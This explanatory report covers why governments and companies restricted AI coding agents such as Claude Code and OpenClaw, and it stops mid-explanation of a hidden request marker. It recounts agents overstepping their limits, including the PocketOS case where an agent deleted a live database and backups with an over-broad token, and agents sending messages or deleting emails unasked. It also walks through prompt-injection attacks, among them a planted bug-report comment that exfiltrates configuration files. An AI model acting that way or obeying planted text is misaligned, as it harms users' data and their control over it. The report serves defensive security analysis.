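# Government and large-company restrictions on AI coding agents with broad system access

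## What a coding agent can reach and why that worries security teams

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software and acts on a computer by running commands, editing files and calling other services. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used examples. Such agents became practical for everyday programming around autumn 2025. Since early 2026, governments, legislatures, banks and technology companies have banned them, limited them to certain staff, or tested them before allowing them. Many of the reasons they give stem from the fact that an agent a developer starts on a work computer can do nearly everything the developer can do there, unless somebody prevents it.

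### The agent loop

The language model inside a coding agent only takes in and produces text. An ordinary program on the developer's machine, called the harness, runs the commands. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes OpenAI's version of this cycle. The harness sends the model the developer's request and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool, for instance to run the command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. The cycle may repeat hundreds of times before the model returns a final message.

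Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a developer who asks Claude Code to fix failing tests. Claude Code might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. The developer doesn't type any of these commands and doesn't have to be watching.

A chatbot only produces text, so the programmer has to copy code out of the conversation, put it in a file and run it. A coding assistant suggests code inside the editor, but a person still accepts each suggestion, then compiles and tests the code. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer, 2026) attributes the agent's advantage to a feedback loop, in which the model receives the compiler's error message and can correct its own mistake without a new prompt. The agent can also look up missing information and install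 software it lacks. The paper favors letting agents work this way for long stretches without supervision, but treats each of these benefits as a risk too.

Product names do not reliably show whether a tool is an assistant or an agent. GitHub Copilot began as a coding assistant and now also works as an agent, so a rule that mentions only "Copilot" does not specify which use it covers.

### What an agent inherits from its user

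Operating systems mostly attach rights to user accounts. When a developer starts an agent in a terminal, the agent and every command it launches run under the developer's account. As Anthropic puts it, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." A server that checks the developer's login cannot tell whether a person or a program sent the request.

On a typical developer's machine, that takes in:

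- **Files.** The project itself, and often the rest of the disk: other projects, notes, downloaded customer data.
- **The shell.** This is the text interface through which a user runs compilers, package installers, scripts and system utilities.
- **Stored credentials.** A credential is a password, key or token that lets software into a system. Developers keep many of them in configuration files, or in environment variables, which are settings that any program started from the same terminal can read.
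- **The internal network.** Test databases, source-code servers and administration pages often accept connections only from inside the company, and the developer's machine is inside.
- **Cloud accounts.** If the developer has already logged in to a cloud provider's command-line tool, the agent can use that login to create, read or delete servers and storage.

*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) uses the term "ambient authority" for rights that a program has merely because of where it runs. Some of this authority is indirect. Many companies test and deploy new code through an automated pipeline that holds keys to the live systems. An agent without any of these keys may still be able to start the pipeline, which then acts with its own, wider rights.

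### Credential scope and least privilege

Credential scope is everything an agent can read, change or delete using the credentials it can reach. It is the reason for restricting agents that relies on the fewest assumptions, because it does not depend on an attacker or a malicious model.

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live data and recent backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms. According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”*, the agent, running in the code editor Cursor, hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting the storage volume that held both at the hosting provider Railway. It used a token it had found, which PocketOS had created only to add and remove web domains. The founder, Jer Crane, said in heise online's *AI agent deletes data* that the token had "blanket authority"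 over Railway's API, including deletion, and that he got no warning of this when it was created. PocketOS eventually recovered the data. Some details come from the agent's own account of its conduct, which is weak evidence, but the evidence that the token had such broad access doesn't depend on that account.

The standard remedy is least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the access its task needs, and only for as long as it needs it. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), a survey of system design around AI models, notes that most agents instead receive a tool's full set of permissions, such as access to the whole file system when a few project files would be enough.

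Convenience explains much of this broad access. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cyber-security agencies from five countries, describes organisations that grant broad access to reduce friction and review it only once, at deployment.

Limiting an agent to the access its task needs is hard because the developer often can't say in advance which files or services a bug will lead to. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a 2026 analysis of attacks on real products, lists guaranteed least privilege as an open problem for this reason. Agents also don't always use the weakest tool that would do. Goel gave a minimal agent a job that needed only file access, and it used the shell in four of ten runs. The agent was built on GPT-5.1, which has since been superseded. Ten runs are too few to estimate the rate reliably, but they show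 that this happens without any hostile input.

### Prompt injection

Credentials that grant wide access are much more dangerous when an agent reads hostile input. Prompt injection is text in a file, web page or message that an AI system reads as data but follows as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre who publishes as David C, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does.

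The weakness arises because a language model receives the developer's request, the project's files and the contents of a web page as one sequence of text and predicts what comes next. Nothing in that process separates commands from data. Databases once had a similar flaw, which programmers fixed by sending commands and data separately. David C doubts that language models will ever allow an equally complete fix. He would rather treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged program that an outsider can trick into misusing its privileges, and focus on limiting what it can do once confused.

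A successful injection makes a chatbot produce bad text, which the user can reject, but it makes a coding agent take actions, as Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*. They also saw agents adapt while carrying out planted instructions. When a first search for stored keys proved slow, the agent tried a narrower one. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know how the victim's machine is laid out.

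In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, explains that it can lead to data theft when an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content that may contain planted instructions, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft. A coding agent with default settings often has all three, because it can read source code and keys, reads bug reports and web pages written by strangers, and can connect to the internet.

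Willison distrusts filters that promise to catch 95% of attacks, since an attacker can keep rephrasing until one gets through. He advises avoiding the combination instead. That is a good rule against data theft, but it doesn't cover destruction. An agent can follow a planted instruction to delete a database without any way to send data out, and at PocketOS there was no planted instruction.

### An illustrative case: one planted instruction, two sets of keys

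In a hypothetical case, a developer at an online shop asks a coding agent to fix a bug that rounds prices wrongly at checkout. The agent opens the public bug report, where a stranger has added a comment worded like a routine debugging step. It asks for the configuration files in the developer's home folder to be sent to an outside address. The model treats the comment as part of the task and issues commands to send the files, and the harness runs them.

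Suppose the injection succeeds in two different setups. In the first, the agent runs on the developer's laptop, where all the developer's keys are stored. In the second, it runs in a separate environment containing one repository (a project's code and its history) and one short-lived token. GitHub, a code-hosting service, issues tokens that expire after an hour and that the requester can restrict to named repositories and permissions.

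| | Developer's full set of keys | One-hour token for one repository |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker can read | Every repository, database and cloud store that the keys open | The code in one repository |
| The attacker can change | The same systems, live services included | That repository, if the token allows writing |
| Access lasts | Until someone notices and cancels each key | An hour at most |
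| The company must then | Replace every key and search every system for changes | Check one hour of changes to one repository |

Some risk remains with the narrow token. A malicious change to the code can remain after the token expires, so a person has to review changes before they go live. If the repository feeds an automated pipeline with keys to live systems, the agent can regain much of the access that the narrow token was meant to remove. The separate environment matters as much as the token, because on the laptop the agent could also have reached the other keys stored there. Narrowing the token also takes deliberate work, because a GitHub token requested without specified permissions gets all the permissions of the app that requested it.

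### Component risk and vendor risk

Many of the official reasons for restricting agents mention "supply-chain risk", a term that covers two kinds of risk. Component risk comes from what an agent installs or loads, such as packages, plugins and skills. Vendor risk comes from the company that makes or runs the agent, including its updates, data collection and home government.

Long before AI, programmers built on other people's packages and attackers slipped malicious code into them. An agent can now choose a package and run it within seconds, without a person checking it first. Skills add a new risk. They are files of instructions that teach an agent how to do a job, so a harmful one may contain only ordinary prose. Liu and colleagues cite a scan by the security company Snyk of 3,984 skills from public registries, which found critical security problems in 13.4% of them. The scan did not measure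 how many people installed those skills. Publishing a skill required only a text file and a week-old GitHub account.

The model usually runs on the vendor's servers, so each round of the agent's loop sends file contents and command output there, and the model's reply determines what runs next on the developer's machine. Vyskočil and colleagues conclude that the vendor can read every prompt and file the agent handles and can execute arbitrary commands. A security team can take this capability seriously without suspecting the vendor, because somebody might break into the vendor's systems or a government might compel the vendor to cooperate.

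The two risks require different evidence. A company can scan a package, pin the version it checked and refuse the rest. But inspecting today's software cannot show what a vendor will do with data it already holds or what it will ship next month, so decisions about vendors rest on contracts, law, trust and sometimes politics.

### Audit gaps

An audit gap occurs when an organisation's records omit an agent's action or do not attribute it to the agent. Agents that inherit a user's rights create such gaps almost automatically. If an agent deletes a table using a developer's login, the database log attributes the deletion to the developer. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that log entries made under a trusted identity look legitimate and so delay detection.

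Agents do keep their own records, but often where investigators can't easily collect or trust them. Claude Code writes each message, tool use and result to a plain text file on the user's machine. A security team sees these files only if it collects them, and a program running as that user can normally alter them. Claude Code also adds a line to code changes crediting the agent, but a setting can turn this off. Records become more scattered when an agent starts other agents or calls outside tools that keep separate logs.

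The agencies recommend giving every agent its own identity and keys, and denying it write access to logs. David C argues for recording failed tool calls too, because attackers usually need several attempts and a run of failures may be the first visible sign of an attack.

### The forms a restriction can take

A **ban** forbids a product, or coding agents in general, on work machines. Technology companies and Chinese state bodies banned OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent that runs on the user's own computer. Banning a product removes all of its risks, including vendor risk, if staff obey the ban, but it also gives up all of the product's benefits.

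A **limit by role** lets only some staff, usually engineers, use agents, on the theory that they can judge what a command will do. But engineers also tend to have the broadest credentials, so this limit reduces the number of agents far more than it reduces the damage any one of them could do.

A **limit by data or system** keeps agents away from, for example, customer records or live servers. The six agencies go furthest, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. How well such a limit works depends on how it is enforced. The University of Vermont's staff page *Claude Code permissions sandboxing* explains that users cannot undo a centrally managed "deny" rule but can widen the file access that the sandbox allows.

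**Required approval** can apply to the tool or to its actions. Approval of the tool, or authorisation, is a formal decision, often made after a security assessment, that staff may use it for stated purposes, with stated data and under stated conditions. Approval of actions means that a person confirms commands before they run, which works as long as the person reads them. Vyskočil and colleagues expect most developers to eventually click "allow all", and Anthropic cites the same approval fatigue as a reason to rely less on prompts. In recent versions of Claude Code, a second AI system reviews most actions by default and blocks risky ones without asking the user. Vyskočil and colleagues object that an input that tricks the first model may also trick the second. As a compromise, the agencies reserve human approval for actions that could do serious harm or are hard to reverse, and they have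 people, not the agent, decide which actions those are.

A **sandbox** is an environment that limits which files, networks and credentials a program can reach. It needs to restrict both files and network access, because an agent with free network access can send out whatever it reads, and one with free file access can alter the system to get a connection. Default settings may leave gaps. As of May 2026, Claude Code's sandbox let commands write only to the project folder but read almost the entire computer, and it did not cover the agent's built-in file tools. Codex likewise relies on tools from outside servers to enforce their own restrictions. Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* recommends running the whole program inside a container, a sealed-off software environment, when a single boundary has to cover everything.

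Vyskočil and colleagues built a system along those lines, called Terok. The agent works freely inside a container. A firewall blocks outgoing connections that the user hasn't allowed, and a vault outside the container inserts keys into requests so that the agent never receives them. Code changes stay in a separate copy of the repository until a person forwards them. The design addresses most of the concerns about credentials and components. It leaves vendor risk out of scope, and the researchers can only suggest keeping a second provider ready or running a model on one's own machines.

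## OpenClaw: bans at technology companies and Chinese state bodies

OpenClaw is a free, open-source AI agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps. In February 2026 several technology companies barred it from work devices, and in March Chinese government agencies, state companies and banks told staff not to install it. The objections mostly concern the agent's access, its add-ons and its default settings. Vendor risk is a minor concern because anyone can read OpenClaw's code and the user chooses which company's model it calls, although that company still receives whatever the agent sends it.

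### An assistant that also runs commands

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, uploaded OpenClaw to GitHub in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. Anthropic raised a trademark complaint, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Agent "Opeunkeullo" That Operates Your PC For You*, and the agent became Moltbot. It took the name OpenClaw in late January 2026. OpenAI hired Steinberger in February 2026, Reuters reported. Chinese users call the agent "the lobster" after its logo, and Chinese agencies use the nickname in official documents.

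*Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a case study by the Singaporean regulator IMDA, lists everyday uses such as compiling research, drafting emails and coordinating schedules. The user messages the agent in WhatsApp, Telegram, Discord or Slack. A program on the user's machine, called the gateway, receives the message, acts as the harness and holds the logins for the connected services.

OpenClaw needs broad access to perform all its functions. Xiamen University Tan Kah Kee College's security briefing, *OpenClaw安全性风险全链路分析及提示*, lists root-level file rights, passwords and API keys, browser history and cookies, and every file and folder on the system. Cookies keep a person logged in to websites, so a program that has them can often act there without a password. Users can grant less access, but the default settings don't push them to. OpenClaw's documentation page *The trust boundary*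 still described sandboxing as off by default in September 2026. OpenClaw runs commands on the host computer without asking the user first.

OpenClaw's makers present it as a personal assistant, but it can write code and run commands, and developers use it as a coding agent. Krebs on Security (2026) quotes the security company Snyk on engineers whose agents fix failing tests and propose code changes while the engineers are away from their desks. China's industry ministry lists software development and IT operations among the agent's typical uses. OpenClaw is also easier for other people to reach than Claude Code or Codex. Its makers point out in their security guidance that if several people can message one agent, each of them can direct it to do anything it has permission to do.

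### The company bans of February 2026

The best-documented company bans are South Korean. Seo (2026) reported in *AI Freely Controls Computers* on 9 February that three firms had recently told employees not to use OpenClaw at work: Kakao, which runs the country's main messaging app; Naver, a search company; and Danggeun, a second-hand marketplace known in English as Karrot. The notices also went to developers, so the bans were not limited by role.

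| Company | Reported | Scope | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kakao | 9 February 2026 | Internal network and work devices | Protecting the company's information assets |
| Naver | 9 February 2026 | Use inside the company | None reported |
| Karrot | 9 February 2026 | Use inside the company; access to OpenClaw and Moltbook blocked | None reported |
| Meta | 16 February 2026 | Not reported | Fear of privacy breaches and unpredictable behavior |

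Bizhankook reports that Karrot blocked Moltbook, a social network for OpenClaw agents. It attributes all three Korean bans to a judgment that existing security systems cannot adequately control agents with access to internal company systems. Kakao did not state this reason explicitly, though it is a plausible reading of the company's one-sentence statement.

The evidence that Meta banned OpenClaw is much weaker. It comes from the OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents. An AI system wrote the entry's summary from a news article. Later in February, Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, described on X how OpenClaw had suddenly begun mass-deleting her messages while she was trying it out. Her account, which Krebs on Security retells, came too late to be the reason for the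 ban. It also doesn't show that Meta staff ignored the ban, since she may have been using her own device and accounts.

The companies banned OpenClaw because of what it could access, and none was reported to have cited an incident of its own. Korean reporters compared the bans with those on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek a year earlier. The DeepSeek bans were largely about personal data leaking through a foreign company's service, whereas OpenClaw is dangerous because of what it can do on the machine where it runs.

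Asia Business Daily reported that Microsoft's AI safety team also called OpenClaw too vulnerable for use in companies. Kim Sunghoon, head of the Korean AI company Upstage, agreed that people should approach such agents cautiously but wanted them to "test and build as much as we can". A company that bans OpenClaw from all work devices would have to set aside separate machines for that kind of testing.

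### The Chinese notices of March 2026

China's industry ministry had warned on 5 February that a badly configured OpenClaw could allow cyberattacks and data leaks. The warning did little to slow adoption. In early March, nearly a thousand people queued at Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen to have engineers install the agent for free, according to local media reports cited in The Online Citizen's *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns*.

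On 11 March Bloomberg reported that state bodies had received notices about OpenClaw in the preceding days. Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) carries the start of the story, and ThePrint's *China restricts govt use of OpenClaw AI apps over security concerns* (2026) the whole of it. The recipients were government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the country's largest banks. The instructions varied:

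- The notices warned recipients against installing OpenClaw on office devices, on security grounds.
- Several recipients had to tell their superiors if they had already installed related apps, so that someone could check the machines and possibly remove the software.
- Some employees, including staff at state-run banks and certain agencies, could not install it on office computers or on personal phones that used the company's network.
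- In one case the ban extended to the families of military personnel.
- Other notices allowed OpenClaw with prior approval.

Bloomberg cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, and the point about military families came from only one of them. Reuters largely confirmed the report the same day with two sources of its own. One said that regulators had told staff at state-owned enterprises not to deploy OpenClaw, in some cases even on personal devices. The other, who worked at a government agency, described a warning about the risks and advice not to install it, but no ban. Reuters could not establish how widespread the ban was. The industry ministry and the regulator of state-owned companies did not immediately answer questions from Bloomberg or Reuters.

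The reports describe Chinese workplace instructions that ranged from advice to prohibition. Nobody has produced a single national order, so the headline of Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* goes somewhat further than the evidence.

The duty to report was probably the most useful of these instructions, because many people had already installed the agent by March and a ban on new installations would have left those copies running. Removing a copy may not be enough, since OpenClaw can keep API keys and chat records in plain text. A security team that finds a copy therefore has reason to replace the keys as well.

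The extension to personal phones also makes technical sense, because a phone on the company's network is already behind its outer defenses. Bloomberg gave no reason for including military families. One guess is that a relative's phone can hold messages, photos and locations that reveal something about a posting.

*Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw* (Liao and Chen, 2026) cites bank staff who said that internal bank networks strictly limited access to such agents. At some brokerages, however, quantitative trading teams were trying OpenClaw for organizing data, generating reports and automating strategy research. Some public institutions inspected OpenClaw installations instead of banning them. The University of Chinese Academy of Sciences' *关于OpenClaw等开源AI智能体网络安全风险排查* is a checklist for people who already run the agent. It has them check whether the gateway is open to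 the campus network, turn on authentication, use a low-privilege account and replace stored keys.

### Public guidance and local subsidies

The public guidance from Chinese agencies is milder and far more detailed than the workplace notices. On 10 March the national computer emergency response team, CNCERT, called OpenClaw's default security settings "extremely fragile", China Daily (2026) reported. CNCERT warned that an attacker who found a way in could easily take full control of the system, and that hidden instructions in a web page could trick the agent into revealing keys. It also warned that the agent might misunderstand its user and delete important emails. It advised institutions and individuals to strengthen network controls, strictly manage plugin sources and keep up with security updates, but did not tell them to stop using OpenClaw.

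In the same week, the industry ministry's vulnerability database, NVDB, published "six dos and six don'ts" drawn up with agent providers and security companies. The full text appears in Huanqiu's *工信部:使用“龙虾”“六要六不要”!* (2026). For office use, NVDB advised running the agent on a separate network segment, away from critical production systems, and keeping complete logs. It also prohibited unapproved OpenClaw agents on internal networks. That rule is the closest in the published guidance to the notices that required prior approval.

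For software development and operations, NVDB advised running the agent in a virtual machine or sandbox rather than directly on live systems. It also advised organisations to test the agent before deployment, never give it administrator rights, blacklist dangerous commands and have a person approve important operations. The blacklist is the weakest of these measures, because a script can delete files without using any blacklisted command. OpenClaw's developers warn that its own block list for connected devices matches only exact command names and does not check the text passed to the shell.

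The advice on skills is to read a skill's code before installing it and to reject any skill that prompts the user to download a ZIP file, run a shell script or enter a password. Users can follow the second part without knowing how to program.

Other state bodies added rules for their own areas. Huanqiu's *国家工业信息安全发展研究中心发布关于工业领域OpenClaw应用的风险预警通报* (2026) reports that a state research center for industrial information security told manufacturers not to give OpenClaw system-level rights, in principle, and never to connect it directly to industrial control networks. The center warned that an agent on an operator's workstation could ignore legitimate instructions, issue faulty ones and halt a production line. At its annual technology conference on 11 March, the central bank called only for a "proactive yet prudent, safe and orderly" approach to AI in finance, not for a ban on a specific product.

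On 22 March, CNCERT and the Cyberspace Security Association of China issued a longer guide. *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026) reports that the guide advises individuals to install OpenClaw only on dedicated devices, virtual machines or isolated containers, not on everyday work computers, and to keep sensitive personal data out of it. For an ordinary office worker, this advice has nearly the same effect as banning OpenClaw from office devices.

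At the same time, local governments were offering money for OpenClaw projects. Shenzhen's Longgang district proposed up to 4 million yuan (about $580,000) for demonstration projects, according to Liao and Chen, while Tom's Hardware reports 2 million yuan for app development under the district's draft policy. A high-tech zone in Hefei offered computing vouchers worth up to 10 million yuan. Districts in Shenzhen and Wuxi offered packages that included free housing, rent-free offices and subsidies of up to $720,000, according to The Online Citizen.

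These policies conflict less than they seem to, because most of the subsidies were for companies that build products on OpenClaw, while the notices governed computers in state workplaces. But some state bodies were adopting the agent themselves. China Daily's *AI assists smart governance in Futian* (2026) describes a localized version for government work that Shenzhen's Futian district launched the same week as the notices. A research center under the city's health commission also held an OpenClaw training session for thousands of people. Reuters could not tell whether the restrictions would affect such projects.

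### How many skills, exposed machines and flaws

Researchers and agencies have counted malicious skills, installations that outsiders can reach over the internet, and flaws in the program itself. The totals vary a lot with the method.

*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) reports that ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry, has more than 5,700 third-party skills. It cites records of 335 malicious ones, often with professional documentation and harmless-looking names. That would be about 6%, but 335 is a running total and may include skills that ClawHub has since removed.

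A larger analysis, in which Koc and colleagues ran three scanning tools on 67,453 skill submissions, shows how uncertain any such rate is. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) reports that for more than 80% of the skills flagged as malicious, only one of the three tools raised an alarm. All three agreed on just 0.69%. Either each tool misses most of the malicious skills or the tools raise many false alarms, and these figures don't show which. In both cases, a company should not rely on a single scanner to vet skills.

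In early 2026 an attacker obtained the publishing credentials of the maintainer of Axios, a JavaScript package, and released a malicious version that reached some OpenClaw installations. The attack did not depend on any flaw in OpenClaw. A security firm found evidence that the malicious code had run on affected machines.

Security companies count exposed OpenClaw instances by scanning the internet for machines that respond the way an OpenClaw gateway does. The Xiamen briefing cites SecurityScorecard's February count of over 135,000. Shanghai Jian Qiao University's *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示* gives a figure of more than 340,000 and explains a major cause: older versions accepted connections from any network by default, not only from the same computer. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper that proposes a classification of AI agents, puts the reported total at about 500,000 by August.

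*ASTELD* also reports more than 30,000 instances with material security risks and more than 15,000 that attackers could take over through known flaws. If these figures and the count of reachable instances cover the same set of machines, about 3% of the reachable instances were directly exploitable. That is still a large number of computers, given what the agent can do on each one.

**Vulnerabilities.** The Xiamen briefing counts at least 110 OpenClaw flaws disclosed by 28 February, three of them with published attack code. The industrial security center reported more than 80 in March. *ASTELD* finds over 100 advisories but just over ten entries in CVE, the international register of software flaws, and attributes such differences to the trackers' counting rules. China's national vulnerability database recorded 111 OpenClaw flaws in the second half of April alone, according to AI Spectrum India.

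Individual flaws are more informative than a count, which doesn't distinguish trivial bugs from disastrous ones. WASOC's *OpenClaw Critical Vulnerabilities* (2026), an advisory from the Western Australian government's security operations center, describes a flaw that let a malicious website hijack a developer's agent without any action by the developer. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity. The center had received no reports of attackers exploiting it on the state government's networks.

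Only versions before 2026.1.29 had this flaw. OpenClaw's version numbers appear to be based on release dates, which would mean a fix existed before the Korean bans became public and more than a month before the Chinese notices.

### What a ban on office devices would have prevented

A ban keeps all of these weaknesses off office machines if employees obey it. How much it protects the organisation depends on where else the organisation's data and logins are stored.

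| Weakness | Effect of a ban on office devices | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious skill | It cannot run on an office machine | The same skill on a home computer that is logged in to work accounts |
| Gateway open to the internet | No office machine runs one | Home machines and rented cloud servers that hold work data |
| Known flaw in an old version | No office machine has the old version | Old versions elsewhere, which an update would fix |
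| Agent exceeds its instructions or follows planted ones | It cannot act on office files or use keys stored there | Any work mail, chat or code that the employee connects from elsewhere |

None of the exposure counts separates office computers from home machines and cloud servers, so nobody can say how many of the 500,000 instances such bans would have removed. Cloud servers probably make up a good share, because China's major cloud platforms all offered one-click installation of OpenClaw. A ban on office computers doesn't cover servers that employees rent privately.

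A ban was stricter than necessary for known flaws. Installing updates promptly would have fixed the vulnerability that the Western Australian center described and protected home machines as well. The case for a ban is stronger when the agent misinterprets its user or obeys a planted instruction, because no update can prevent that.

*Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) sorts reported OpenClaw security failures into eight types of weakness. Access problems are the largest group at 35.3%, and include open gateways, weak authentication, permissive defaults and agents that overstep their permissions. Exposure accounts for 18.4%, injection for 16.7%, and unsafe skills, plugins and other dependencies for 11.7%. One user had connected the agent to Discord and Telegram, and it began sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. The percentages are shares of reported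 weaknesses, which people notice and write up unevenly, and they do not measure damage. Even so, they suggest that better defaults would remove a good part of the problem without a ban.

A ban that covers only OpenClaw by name would also miss the variants released by Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax. Bloomberg's phrase "related apps" suggests that at least some notices covered these. Staff may also keep using the agent without saying so. China's cyber-security standards committee, TC260, addressed this problem in draft guidelines at the end of March. Trivium China's *TC260 drafts OpenClaw guidelines* (2026) uses the phrase "shadow agent" in its summary of them.

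### The developers' fixes and reply

OpenClaw's developers have closed some of the gaps that the agencies complained about. By default, the gateway now accepts connections only from the same computer, and it won't open to a network unless authentication works. These changes address the main cause of the exposed instances, but only for people who update. A built-in audit command checks an installation for open gateways, loose file permissions and risky plugins, and can repair a few of these faults.

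Users who want isolation can also run commands in a container that, by default, has no network access and cannot alter its own system files. For coding work, OpenClaw can use a disposable cloud machine with credentials that last ten minutes and no permanent keys to GitHub or cloud services. This setup resembles the narrow, short-lived token that limits the damage from a planted instruction.

The developers reject other criticisms. They describe OpenClaw as an assistant for one trusted user and say that running commands without approval in that setting is "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". They usually close reports of prompt injection without action unless the attack also gets past a login, a policy or a sandbox. They concede that no setup is "perfectly secure".

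This argument is partly right. A planted instruction can mislead any agent that reads outside text, and no patch to OpenClaw will change how language models work. But the argument holds only if the agent's instructions come from a trusted user, and prompt injection lets outsiders supply them. A standard installation has the sandbox off and no approval step, so little would stop the resulting command, and that makes the default unsuitable for an office even if it is intentional.

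OpenClaw's developers recommend much the same setup for companies as the Chinese agencies do. They say a team that shares an agent should run it on a dedicated machine, virtual machine or container, with its own user account and no personal logins. But companies have to configure this themselves, and employees who installed OpenClaw on their own initiative in early 2026 mostly got the default settings.

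### Where the restrictions stand

The March notices were internal, so outsiders cannot tell which still apply. The public rules have moved toward controlled use. In April, China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body, published a guide to the risks of OpenClaw and similar agents (AIIA, 2026). The guide describes pilot projects in finance, manufacturing and government that run these agents privately, on isolated internal networks and with minimal permissions.

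TC260 consulted on its draft, which dealt with "OpenClaw-type" agents, from 31 March to 15 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation* (2026). The final guidelines cover AI agents in general and came out on 1 July, the same month as the industry ministry's alert on Claude Code. According to MLex's *China issues new guidelines on deployment, use of AI agents* (2026), they call for a security assessment before an organisation puts an agent into use. They also cover later stages, up to the agent's suspension. USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*, a trade association notice, says they are meant to help users comply with existing law, which makes them closer to official advice than to a new prohibition.

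Singapore reached a similar position, with no earlier reports of a ban. The *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026), from the country's cyber-security agency (CSA), credits such agents with real productivity benefits, warns of serious risks and refers readers to the regulator's case study on responsible deployment.

China has also begun to certify products of this kind, though the known certificates do not cover OpenClaw. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, planned to start trials of trustworthiness standards for agents in late March. In April, Xiaomi announced that its phone agent, miclaw, was among the first to pass the academy's "Claw" evaluation for smartphone assistants (TechNode, 2026). In July, 66 devices from 17 companies received the first Level 3 certificates under a national standard for AI devices (Caixin, *China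 Issues First Level 3 Certifications Under AI Device Grading System*, 2026).

Certification works better for a phone assistant than it would for OpenClaw. Xiaomi controls the model, the software and the device, so the product the academy tested is close to the one customers use. The safety of an OpenClaw installation depends on its version, skills and settings, and on the credentials its owner has given it, so an office that wants to approve the agent would have to assess its own installation.

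## Claude Code in China: Alibaba's ban and the industry ministry's alert

At the end of June 2026, developers found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was adding a hidden marker to some of its requests that indicated whether the user seemed to be in China or to have ties to a Chinese AI lab. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, then put Claude Code on a list of high-risk software and banned it at work from 10 July. On 8 July the National Vulnerability Database (NVDB), the industry ministry's platform that had published advice on OpenClaw in March, warned of a "backdoor" in Claude Code and told users to uninstall the affected versions or upgrade. The case is mainly about vendor risk, because Anthropic had written the hidden code itself and shipped it without announcing it.

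### Why Anthropic was looking for Chinese users

Anthropic does not offer its models in China, and in September 2025 it also barred companies under Chinese control. 李 reports in *商业炒作!美国一AI模型扬言禁止中企使用* that an Anthropic executive thought the rule could apply to ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, and estimated that it would cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Anthropic feared that Chinese companies would build applications that ended up serving military and intelligence agencies, and that they would improve their own AI through distillation (training one AI model on the outputs of another). China's foreign ministry objected to the politicisation of trade and technology.

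Many Chinese programmers used Claude anyway. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* describes a trade in accounts on Telegram and the shopping site Taobao. It also describes "transfer stations", businesses that buy access to Anthropic's models outside China and resell it to users inside. These users are hard for Anthropic to identify because their requests reach it from the reseller's account and internet address.

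Distillation is also hard to detect from the volume of use alone. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, and a programmer who runs a coding agent every day can easily produce as many. Anthropic acknowledged that distillation is common and legitimate when, for example, a lab uses it to make smaller versions of its own models, but objected that the three labs had broken its terms of service and regional restrictions.

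In June, Anthropic made the same kind of accusation against Alibaba. AsiaOne's *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says* (2026), a Reuters story, cites a letter in which Anthropic accused Alibaba of extracting Claude's capabilities in the largest known attack of its kind on the company. Anthropic argued that the extraction would help China catch up with Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's advanced models. Because the letter comes from a competitor, it is not independent evidence of what Alibaba did.

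Anthropic had already built at least one covert countermeasure into Claude Code. When the program's source code leaked at the end of March, the developer alex000kim (2026) found a feature that injected fake tools into requests to spoil the data of anyone trying to copy the model.

### What the hidden code checked and sent

The Reddit user LegitMichel777 first exposed the marker, according to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*. *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* (Thereallo, 2026) gives the fullest technical account. Thereallo, an independent developer, had been inspecting version 2.1.196 for privacy reasons. Anthropic publishes Claude Code in compressed form, with meaningless function names, so Thereallo had to work out what the relevant functions did. The copy Thereallo inspected carried Anthropic's digital signature, dated 29 June,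 which makes it very unlikely that someone else had inserted the code.

Claude Code tells the model the date in a line such as "Today's date is 2026-06-30." The hidden function could change the apostrophe and the hyphens in that line. It worked as follows:

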